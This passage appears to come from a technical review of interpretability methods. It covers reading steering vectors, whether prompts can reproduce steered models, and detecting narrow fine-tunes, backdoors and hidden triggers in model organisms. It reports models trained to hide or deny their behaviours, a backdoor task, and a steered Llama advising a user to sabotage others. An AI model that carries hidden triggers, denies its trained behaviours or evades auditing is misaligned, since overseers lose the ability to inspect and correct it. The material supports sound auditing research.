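Most of these readers are trained on activations that a model computes while processing text. A steering vector is typically a difference between such activations, and subtraction removes whatever they have in common. Suppose German texts have an average activation of (10, 3) and English texts (10, 1). The steering vector is then (0, 2). Both averages point almost entirely along the first coordinate, which is zero in the steering vector. Rescaling the steering vector to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't help, because it still points in a direction that rarely or never appeared in the reader's training data.

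An adapter's performance depends heavily on the type of vector it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues trained a larger and a smaller adapter on the same topic differences. The larger one did very well on new topic differences, but on one set of sparse-autoencoder features, only 22% of the texts written from its descriptions activated the right feature. The smaller adapter reached 39%, and SelfIE without any training reached 30%.

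Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracles to accept differences between activations. They report that the oracles gave useful answers about differences between a base model and a fine-tuned one, although the training data contained no activation differences. *Dreaming Vectors*, a forum post, found in a small test on Gemma-2-9B that an Activation Oracle also favoured the intended concept when given ordinary contrastive steering vectors. However, a vector that an oracle associates with a concept doesn't necessarily steer the model towards it.

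Another option is to steer the model and read the resulting activations, which look more like the reader's training data. Bazzani and Mossing did this with contrastive vectors for 58 concepts. They added each vector at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model processed 48 educational web pages, then used an autoencoder to describe the steered activations. Its descriptions mentioned the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than layer 24, the layer it was trained on. A version that read many layers at once also did better.

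The test was easier than an audit in two ways. For the main score, the added vector was as long as a typical activation, which is strong steering. The judge model was also given the concept and only had to decide whether the description was drifting towards it. An auditor who doesn't know the concept would have to separate the vector's effect from the description's ordinary content about the web page, for example by comparing descriptions of the same page with and without steering.

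Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar method to put weaker steering into words. They steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, at about a tenth of the typical activation length. On all six evaluations, the descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was steered towards the idea and less often when it was steered away, even where the model's own answers never mentioned it.

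A steering vector can also be described by how it changes the model's answers, rather than by what it resembles inside the model. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits steering vectors into components, steers a model with each component on a set of general instructions, and has a judge model describe how the steered answers differ from the ordinary ones. These descriptions can only cover effects that appear on the chosen instructions.

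### From description to instruction

"Backpropagation in neural networks" may describe a steering vector perfectly, but it isn't an instruction. If the phrase is placed before a question about cooking, the base model might ignore it, explain backpropagation first, or ask what the user means, while the steered model might bring neural networks into the recipe. To turn the description into a candidate prompt, someone has to add what the model should do with the topic and when, if the description doesn't already say.

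The description also leaves out the vector's strength. Activation Oracles, autoencoders and the adapters of Pepper and colleagues all rescale a vector before reading it, so v and 5v lead to the same description. But v might change the emphasis slightly while 5v makes the text incoherent, so one description can't be an equivalent prompt for both.

The scoring method that Pepper and colleagues used for sparse-autoencoder features comes closest to testing a description as a prompt. They asked a model to write text matching the description, then checked whether that text activated the feature. On Llama-3.3-70B, 69.7% of the texts written from the best adapter's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the labels used in training. They also measured whether a description helps to recognise texts that activate the feature, and the two scores sometimes favoured different descriptions.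 A broad description can fit many such texts without being specific enough to make a model produce them.

Activating a feature once in a text is still much easier than behaving like a steered model. A direct test would be to rewrite the description as an instruction, give it to the base model with questions the reader had not seen, and measure the KL divergence from the steered model at several steering strengths.

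## Whether any prompt can reproduce a steered model

The searches described so far assume that a matching prompt exists. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt gives the base model exactly the same activations as a steered model, but some prompt might still make it behave in nearly the same way.

### Why prompts leave gaps

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies this property in the building blocks of modern networks, which take continuous vectors as input. Von Strauss (2025) reports in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the paper found common blocks to be generically surjective.

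A prompt can't supply just any vector, because it has to consist of tokens. GPT-2, for example, reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts. Because that number is finite, the activations that prompts can produce in any layer are isolated points.

The number of prompts is finite, but that doesn't determine how wide the gaps are between the points they can reach. If prompts could be arbitrarily long, they would still be countable, but countably many points can lie as close together as the fractions on a number line.

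### The collision function

Steering starts from a reachable point and moves away from it. The theorem has to show that it doesn't land on another reachable point. Take a question s, a candidate prompt s′ and a steering vector v applied at strength 1. Write r(s′; θ) for the base model's activation at some position of s′, where θ stands for the model's weights. Write q(s; θ) for what the steered model computes at some position of s just before adding v. Mishra and colleagues define the collision function

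g(θ, v) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (q(s; θ) + v)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the candidate reproduces the steered activation.

Like the distance function in the injectivity proof, g is real-analytic. If a real-analytic function is zero throughout even a tiny region, all its power series coefficients there are zero, and the function is zero everywhere. So if g is positive anywhere, its zeros fill no volume. For example, (θ₁ − θ₂)² is zero only on a diagonal line in the plane. A line has no area, so a randomly chosen point misses it with probability one. The function max(0, θ) isn't analytic, and it is zero whenever θ ≤ 0. Von Strauss therefore places networks built from that function slightly outside the formal argument.

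It is now enough to find one setting of the weights, called a witness, for which g is positive. The same reasoning applies to every pair of prompts. The union of finitely many sets with zero volume also has zero volume, so random initial weights almost surely avoid all the collisions. Ordinary training preserves this property for the same reason it preserves injectivity.

### Random, averaged and forced vectors

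The proof is shortest for a random steering vector. Setting v to zero turns g into the function from the injectivity proof, for which Nikolaou and colleagues already built a witness.

Steering vectors used in practice are usually the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. They depend on the same weights as the activations they modify, so adding one to a prompt's activation might happen to give exactly another prompt's activation. This does happen if each set contains only one prompt, because adding the vector to the second prompt's activation gives the first prompt's. The theorem for averaged vectors therefore requires at least two prompts in each set. It also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that, within each set, no position has the same token in every prompt.

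In one of the witnesses, every layer passes its input through unchanged, so an activation is the embedding of its token. Suppose the question's last token has the embedding (1, 0), the candidate's last token has (0, 1), and all other tokens have (0, 0). A collision would require v = (−1, 1), which happens only if every positive prompt ends with the candidate's last token and every negative prompt ends with the question's. If half of the positive prompts end with the candidate's last token and all other prompts in both sets end with unrelated tokens, v is (0, 0.5). The steered activation is (1, 0.5), and g is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

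Mishra and colleagues call their assumptions realistic, but chat prompts usually begin and end with the same formatting tokens, which violates the last assumption as written. The witness above still works, because a token that ends every prompt in both sets cancels out in the subtraction.

Someone could also choose v to force a collision at one position. By the third theorem, the activations then almost surely differ at the next position, because steering adds the same vector there too. Suppose the question's activations at two successive positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the candidate's are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Adding (0, 2) produces a match at the first position but turns the second activation into (0, 3) instead of (3, 1). The theorem also covers vectors made from a single pair of prompts.

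### Looking for the prompt anyway

Mishra and colleagues then searched for matching prompts for chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. One of their steering vectors was a persona vector for "evil", which they added at the middle layer while the models answered ten questions. When a user asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, Llama normally suggested setting clear goals, learning skills and building a network. With steering, it advised the user not to waste time on mediocre people or hesitate to sabotage others.

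SipIt recovered the questions from ordinary activations but found no match for the steered ones. The nearest tokens mostly reproduced the original question, word for word in the case of the career question. Stronger steering didn't bring the activations closer to those of another prompt.

Simple geometry makes this less surprising. Steering at strength λ moves the activation in the steered layer by exactly λ‖v‖. If that distance is 2 and every other token's activation is at least 5 from the original, then every other token's activation is at least 3 from the steered one, so the original token is the nearest. SipIt also considers only prompts of the same length as the question, so it would not find a persona instruction placed in front of the question.

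To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples before the question, each with an answer from the steered model. They compared the activations on the question and answer with the steered ones. The match was closest with no examples. In Llama, the distance grew as they added examples, even though the model's answers became more like the steered model's. In the other two models, the distance hardly grew. The researchers ran this test only with a vector that makes models refuse less often.

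Matching behaviour therefore did not require matching activations. But the growing distance is harder to interpret, because any long text before a question changes the activations, whatever behaviour it encourages. A control with unrelated examples would show how much of the increase in distance comes from length and topic alone.

In one smaller experiment, the researchers put a steered answer in the prompt and told Llama to copy it. The model reproduced the answer word for word, but its activations on those words still differed from the steered ones. This shows that a prompt can match a steered model's output without matching its internal state, although a prompt that contains the answer doesn't help with other questions.

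Trained soft prompts of up to 15 vectors also failed to reproduce the steered answers. The theorem can't explain this failure, because it doesn't apply to soft prompts, whose vectors can vary continuously. A weak search is a more likely explanation, and it could also explain why some of the searches for text prompts failed.

### How close a prompt could come

A steered activation is at most λ‖v‖ from the nearest activation a prompt can produce, because the original question without steering produces one at exactly that distance. The nearest one could be much closer. The theorem gives no lower bound on the distance, and Mishra and colleagues leave finding one for future work.

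Heyman and Vandeputte found that two wordings of an instruction can be further apart than a prompt and its best imitation, so requiring a prompt to match a steered model exactly is a stricter standard than anyone applies to prompts. But they trained their method to imitate a prompt, and an arbitrary steering vector may be much further from any text.

The theorem also treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, while computers store rounded ones. Rounding can turn two nearby activations into the same one. Von Strauss shows that prompts remain distinct if the rounding step δ satisfies

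δ < m / √d,

where m is the smallest distance between any two prompts' activations and d is the number of coordinates. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.62 apart, and d is 4,096. For the prompts they tested, any step below about 0.0097 would therefore be safe.

Von Strauss also looked for collisions between prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models, using prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. He found none in full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few with 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding could also make a steered activation identical to a prompt's if the two were close enough. Mishra and colleagues saw no sign of this in a version of Llama compressed to 4 bits, though their theorem doesn't cover that version.

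### Different activations, same behaviour

A prompt probably can't reproduce the steered model's output probabilities exactly either, since they are also analytic functions of the weights. But behavioural equivalence doesn't require an exact match, and distance between activations is a poor indicator of it.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the later layers use only the first. The steering vector (2, 0) moves a question's activation from (1, 2) to (3, 2). Another prompt, with the activation (3, 5), produces exactly the same output as the steered model, even though its activation is 3 away from (3, 2). A search for the nearest activation would instead choose the original question, which is only 2 away but produces a different output.

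Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, develop this idea for steering vectors. For weak steering, the change in the model's next-token scores is approximately

λJv,

where the matrix J records how each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have nearly the same effect, even though they lead to different activations.

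In their main test, they added random vectors of length one, at right angles to v, to steering vectors for five traits such as formality and politeness. The trait scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 on Qwen2.5-3B. Researchers usually call anything below 0.2 negligible.

This test is weaker than the algebra. A vector of length one may be tiny compared with the steering vector, and the scores would also barely change if the steering had little effect. In one comparison, two sentiment vectors had similar effects although they pointed in largely opposite directions, as one would expect if neither had much effect. J also differs between inputs, so a change to v that makes no difference for one question may matter for another. *Activation Flow* (2026) therefore describes the result as applying to a single layer and only to first order.

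*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides separate support. Braun built steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt and tested them on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions depending on the type of prompt, but worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same sets.

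Braun also notes that a steering vector may work on average but have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. A fully equivalent prompt would have to reproduce those failures. A clear instruction might produce the intended trait more consistently than the vector does, and so match the steered model less well.

Akar's suffixes are still the most direct evidence that text can reproduce a steering effect. They made Gemma-2-2B answer in German almost as often as the steering vector did, even though, by the theorem, they almost surely didn't reproduce the steered activations exactly.

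### Prompts as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that prompting and steering both change a model's beliefs about which concept fits the current context, such as which persona it should adopt. They treat examples in the prompt as evidence for a concept, and steering as a change to the concept's prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before any evidence.

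If P is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, the log odds are ln(P / (1 − P)). Bigelow and colleagues model them as

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here b reflects the model's initial belief, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The other constants are fitted to the model's answers. A positive α makes each new example count for less than the one before. The steering term rests on the assumption that the log odds depend on the activation h only through a weighted sum of its coordinates, w·h. Adding a vector to h then raises the log odds by the same amount for every input.

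They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, such as narcissism and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 examples of the persona's answers, then answered yes or no to whether it would say a new statement. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98. The formula also predicts how many examples are needed before the persona's answer becomes the more likely one, which is the point where the log odds are zero. These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured values.

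If the formula is right, a set of examples can replace a steering vector. Suppose the log odds are 2m − 4 + √N.

| Steering strength | Examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 8 | −1.17 | 0.24 |

Even under this account, a fixed prompt can match steering in one context and fall short in another. For a question on its own, four examples have the same effect as steering at strength 1. If the conversation already contains four examples, steering raises the probability to 0.50, while four more examples raise it only to 0.24.

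The main experiments measure the probability of a one-word answer, averaged over many questions, so they don't show that prompting and steering agree on individual questions or in longer answers. They also treat each concept as either present or absent, and use one method to make all the steering vectors. The formula fails when steering is very strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini.

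Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but object that no set of examples is guaranteed to reproduce the internal states that steering creates. The belief account and the theorem are compatible. If a belief depends only on w·h, activations with the same w·h express the same belief even if they differ in every other respect, just as (3, 2) and (3, 5) gave the same output above. Under the belief account, some prompts should match steering on the measured answers, though the theorem implies that their activations will still differ.

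### Steered answers that prompts may not produce

Strong steering may also produce answers unlike any the model gives in response to text. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven possible answers form a loop, with the days in order. The researchers then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the loop.

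The model's answer passed through the days in order along the loop. On the straight line across the middle, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and at times an unrelated token became more likely than any day. Across four such tasks, the output probabilities on straight paths were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range as those on curved paths. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern on artificial curved surfaces, where stronger steering pushed points further off the surface.

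There may be no equivalent prompt for such outputs, even in the behavioural sense. But Wurgaft and colleagues defined the normal range using only the model's answers to simple questions about days, months, letters and ages. They did not include prompts like one asking the model to choose at random between Monday and Thursday, which might also split the probability between two distant days.

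## Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations and weights

A narrow fine-tune often shifts a model's activations in much the same way whatever the input. An auditor can extract that shift and read it with the tools built for steering vectors. Reading the weight diff directly looks much harder, because fine-tuning can change every weight matrix, while a steering vector changes a model in one place.

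Cloud and Slocum (2025) suggest in *Narrow finetuning is different* that training on narrow data can make the concepts in that data prominent throughout the model, because the data contain nothing unrelated to correct this. General-purpose training, by contrast, covers so many subjects that no single topic helps with every example. Models that Slocum trained to believe false facts sometimes mentioned them in only loosely related conversations. In an informal logit-lens analysis, two other researchers found the facts in the models' activations even before anyone had asked a relevant question.

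### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed this observation into a method, the Activation Difference Lens. It needs both models but none of the training data:

1. Run the base model and the modified model on 10,000 random web texts, and record the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens.
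2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the modified model's and average over the texts.
3. Read the five resulting vectors through the vocabulary, using the logit lens and a version of Patchscopes that returns single tokens.
4. Add a multiple of each vector to the modified model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. Use the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.

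Averaging removes changes that depend on the text. If fine-tuning shifts the activation by (2, 1) on one text and by (2, −1) on another, the average is (2, 0). Step 4 then exaggerates this average shift, which the modified model already has.

The researchers tested a Qwen2.5-7B model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its vectors decoded to tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added one of the vectors and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The vectors from a model trained on risky financial advice decoded to "stocks", "options" and "investments".

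Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test auditing methods. The organisms were built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned a game of hinting at a secret word, and one was the cat model. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens were relevant to the fine-tune, depending on the type of organism and the model.

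To test whether this was enough to identify a fine-tune, the researchers gave the tokens and some steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A comparison agent received ordinary answers instead of steered ones, and no tokens. A grader with the correct answer scored each agent's description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
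|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the false-fact models, the agent earned a grade of 2 for naming the topic, such as advice on baking cakes. Higher grades required specific claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. The agent therefore identified the general subject of nearly every fine-tune but the details of fewer than a third.

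The method doesn't seem to need the exact model the fine-tune started from. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers replaced the chat model in step 1 with its pretrained predecessor, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent's grades did not change significantly.

### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document concerns the same subject, a constant shift towards that subject lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the base activation's component. For example, if the average difference points along (0, 1), the base activation is (3, 1) and the fine-tuned activation is (4, 5), the result is (4, 1).

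In all three models the researchers tested, this made the fine-tuning data harder to predict. For the Qwen and Llama models, it also made ordinary web text easier to predict, which fits the overfitting account. For the Gemma model, web text became slightly harder to predict, but by about the same amount as when they replaced an unrelated direction.

Adding unrelated data to the training weakened the trace. Minder and colleagues held the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and mixed in increasing amounts of web text. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the trace considerably, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well when web text was added, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. General chat training left little or no detectable trace.

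### Fine-tunes that act as one constant vector

An average difference can exist even if a fine-tune does something different on each input. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found adapters that do nearly the same thing on every input. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks whose point is never stated in the data. In one, the model always chose the safer of two options, without labels showing which was safer, and could later describe itself as cautious. In others, it had to work out which city or function a code name stood for.

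A rank-one adapter can only add vectors along a single line, but the adapters in this study had rank 64 and could have added vectors in a 64-dimensional space. The researchers compared the vectors that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example with those it added at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute value of the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones, was close to 1 for almost every pair.

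They then averaged the directions into one steering vector and used it in place of the adapter. On the function task, this reproduced much of the adapter's effect in early layers, although results varied more and the model generalised less well. Steering vectors trained directly matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except a backdoor task, where neither generalised.

Some weight updates can therefore be treated as steering vectors, so methods for reading steering vectors apply to them. But the researchers measured the similarities on adapters confined to one layer, which leaves less room for complicated changes than an adapter in every layer. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that weight updates and steering are not interchangeable in general. A weight update inside a layer changes only what the layer computes, while steering after the layer acts on the sum of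 the layer's computation and the input carried by the skip connection. In the paper's experiments, training both together worked better than training either alone.

A constant vector is also not always readable. For the cautious model, the logit lens returned "lowering", "cautious", "reductions", "clarinet" and words for "reduce" or "less" in several other languages. The vectors for the city and function tasks gave no interpretable tokens. On the function task, vectors from different training runs pointed in quite different directions, so comparing a new vector with a list of known ones might not identify it.

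A list of words can miss the condition under which a behaviour appears. In the backdoor task, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. A single vector, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, produced this behaviour on new examples of the same kind. Wang, Engels and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last one attends to, so it makes a difference only when the trigger is present. Even if such a vector could be read as "risk", that word would not reveal the trigger.

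### Reading the weight diff directly

Activation differences depend on the texts that the auditor runs. The weight diff doesn't, and singular value decomposition (SVD) splits it into parts ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v by adding to the output along one direction u, with strength σ. All the directions have length one. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions.

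Suppose the weight update ΔW has rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). It is the sum of two parts. The first has strength 10, input direction (0.6, 0.8) and output direction (1, 0). The second has strength 1, input direction (0.8, −0.6) and output direction (0, 1). For the input (3, 4), which lies along the first input direction, the update adds (50, 0) to the output. For the input (4, −3), which has the same length but lies along the second input direction, it adds only (0, 5). An auditor with time to examine only one output direction should examine (1, 0).

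For a LoRA adapter, it is better to examine the SVD of the update than the stored matrices B and A. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) point out in *W2T* that many different pairs of matrices give the same update. For example, doubling B and halving A changes both matrices but not the model's behaviour. The SVD depends only on the product BA, so it is the same for all such pairs, except for the signs of the directions and cases where two strengths are equal.

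Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the SVD to describe fine-tunes in words. In each layer, they decomposed the weight changes in two matrices, one in the attention block and one in the MLP, and kept the top 20 output directions of each. They ran the modified model on a million conversations and, for each direction, found the ten conversations with activations pointing most strongly along it and the ten with activations pointing most strongly the opposite way. GPT-5.1 summarised these conversations in at most ten words. One summary was "Math word problems; assistant begins solutions with 'Understand the problem'."

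They applied this to chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, all of which had been broadly fine-tuned. Qwen had 26 directions whose labels mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emoji most, but did not reflect the large gap between OLMo and Llama. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. About 0.1% of the examples that the researchers sampled from OLMo's public training data concerned Midjourney.

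The number of labels on a subject was a poor guide to its share of the data. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's sampled data but appeared in none of its labels. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, and they recommend checking the labels against what the model does.

Although the directions come from the weights alone, their labels come from conversations, so a behaviour that never appears in those conversations gets no label. This matters most for backdoors. The researchers also used the directions to flag activations outside their usual range. For eight of nine types of backdoored model, this method flagged at least 93% of answers to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It can detect a trigger once someone uses it, but an auditor can't use it to find out what the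 trigger is beforehand.

### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

Another way to interpret a weight diff is to compare it with one whose meaning is known. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes how to make such a reference. The researchers use the cheaper form of context distillation, on answers to simple questions, to store a system prompt that asks for a trait in one copy of a model and a prompt that asks for its opposite in another. If the copies have weights θ₊ and θ₋, the reference direction is

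w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Adding w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and on sycophancy it changed the content of answers more effectively than activation steering did.

The researchers made such a direction for "evil" and measured its cosine similarity to the weight diffs of other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, the similarity separated models trained on data known to cause broad misbehaviour from models trained on control data, without anyone having to observe a model misbehaving. The method gives a single number for a trait the auditor chose beforehand, and the researchers doubt in their post that it would be much use in practice.

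The method suggests a way to translate a weight diff back into text, because each reference direction comes from a known pair of prompts. An auditor with a large library of these directions could find the closest match to an unknown weight diff and try its prompt on the base model. The post doesn't test this, and it lists direct translation from LoRA adapters to text as future work.

### The overtraining objection

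Minder and colleagues warn that their success on model organisms may be limited evidence about behaviours that arise in ordinary training, because the traces may come from overfitting to unusually uniform data. The weak traces after chat training and after mixing support this explanation.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection with 61 organisms built on two models of about a billion parameters. Each organism had one of three quirks: believing false facts about cake baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any remaining differences in readability should come mainly from how the organisms acquired the quirk.

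The most realistic method added the quirk during the stage of the model's original training in which it learns to prefer some answers over others. An investigator using an Activation Oracle identified the quirk in these organisms only 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained organisms.

The researchers also trained new models of a different type on the organisms' answers. These students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers did, but the investigator identified the quirks only 16.3% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original organisms are easy to read partly because their training data are written in an unnatural style, and the students were not trained on those data. If so, some of the text that a reader produces describes the training documents rather than the behaviour.

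Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data had less consistent effects than Minder and colleagues had reported. With equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant. In the earlier experiments, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, which may partly explain why the trace faded.

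Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found evidence against a simple version of the objection, that organisms are readable because crude training damaged them. They re-examined 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and scores on a general knowledge test. A second set of organisms, trained to follow hidden decision rules, showed a similar pattern. But organisms trained on synthetic documents about cake baking still had clear traces of the topic in their activations, as Minder and colleagues would expect.

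How much the objection matters depends on what an auditor is examining. Cloud and Slocum note that customers of commercial fine-tuning services also train models on narrow data, and an adapter trained this way may well have a strong trace. The evidence gives much less reason to expect a strong trace from a quirk that came from a developer's main training.

### From a topic to an instruction

All these methods produce a topic, a list of words or a short label. As with descriptions of steering vectors, a person or a model still has to turn that into an instruction. For the organism that favours Italian food, "Italian" could become prompts as different as "prefer Italian dishes when the user asks about food" and "bring up Italy in every answer".

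In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the agent did part of this work by forming a hypothesis and checking it against both models. But its task was to describe the fine-tune, and the researchers didn't test its descriptions as prompts for the base model.

Even people who know the behaviour can find it hard to write an equivalent prompt. Szablewski and colleagues wrote instructions and revised them several times to give unmodified models the same three quirks. The prompted models still showed a quirk on up to 12.5% of prompts that should not have triggered it, while the trained model organisms in the main comparison never exceeded 1%.

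## Models trained to describe fine-tunes

Someone could ask a modified model how it has changed instead of extracting a topic from its activations or weights. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that their fine-tuned models could sometimes describe behaviours that nobody had described to them. The Gemma model that called itself cautious after training on unlabelled choices is a similar case.

Without further training, such self-reports are unreliable. Goel and colleagues asked their adapters with hidden topics, "What topic were you trained on?" A judge model scored each answer against the true topic on a scale from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-4B averaged 1.21. In *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described their trained behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones.

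A fine-tuned model may fail to describe its own behaviour for several reasons. Fine-tuning examples usually show a behaviour without including questions about it, so the training doesn't reward a correct self-description. If the behaviour needs a trigger, the model answers questions without the trigger as an ordinary assistant would. Adding the trigger improved the answers in Goel and colleagues' test, but only to an intermediate score. Developers can also train a model to deny what it does, as they did for the 56 models in AuditBench, a benchmark for auditing methods.

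### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues call the task of answering questions about a weight diff WeightDiffQA. Their method for it, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), has five steps:

1. Choose a label, such as "Harry Potter".
2. Give a language model a system prompt telling it to be a fan of that topic, and collect its answers to ordinary questions.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the questions and answers, without the system prompt.
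4. Repeat this for thousands of labels.
5. Train one further adapter, A, that makes each modified model answer a fixed question with its own label.

Write Mᵢ for the i-th modified model, yᵢ for its label and q for the question. Step 5 minimises

L(A) = average over i of −ln P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ + A),

where Mᵢ + A is the modified model with the reader's adapter added. If a label has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss for that label is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 ≈ 0.92. Only A changes during this training. Because A is the same for every model, it can lower the loss on all of them only by making each answer depend on the model it is attached to.

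For the main test, Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters like the one about the NBA, each with a different topic hidden behind a three-digit code prefix. They trained the reader on 4,660 of them and kept 100 for testing. The reader averaged 4.76 out of 5 on Qwen3-4B and 4.82 on Gemma-3-4B, although the question never included the code. This was about as good as asking each modified model 20 questions with the code in front and having another model guess the topic from the answers. Without the code, that method scored only 1.38 on Qwen3-4B.

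The reader also still worked after some changes to the fine-tunes. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, the reader scored 4.66 if the character was at the start of the message and 4.58 if it was at a random position. The reader remained accurate on higher-rank adapters and fully fine-tuned Gemma models, but did worse on fully fine-tuned Qwen models.

A second experiment required whole sentences. For each of 8,860 invented news headlines, the researchers generated 100 stories that spread the headline's content over several paragraphs, and trained an adapter on the stories alone. A reader trained on most of these adapters then had to state the headline. It did well, but neither reader was of any use on the other's task:

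| Reader | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma-3-4B | Headlines, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Another model converted each answer into a topic or a headline before grading, so answers in the wrong format don't explain the low scores. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training data. Each reader was trained on only one kind of fine-tune and one question, so it could succeed without learning anything that applies to weight diffs in general.

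### Why triggers are harder to recover than topics

Goel and colleagues also trained a reader to state the three-digit code instead of the topic. It got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. With 1,000 possible codes, random guessing would average about 0.5 correct answers in 500 attempts.

They suggest an analogy with a short program that runs its input through SHA-256, a hash function, and returns "yes" if the result equals a stored value and "no" otherwise. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string. The string is easy to compute, but there is no practical way to work backwards from it to the text. Anyone who reads the program can therefore see that it can return "yes", but not which input would make it do so. Similarly, a reader may only need to set off some version of a hidden behaviour to name it, but naming the trigger means running the model's trigger detector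 backwards.

Goel and colleagues call this partly speculation, and the analogy has limits. An auditor who knew that the trigger was a three-digit code could try all 1,000 of them, so this reader's failure to get the code from the weights doesn't show that the code is impossible to find. Goel and colleagues suggest combining readers with search methods such as GCG, which have worked well for finding triggers when the behaviour is already known.

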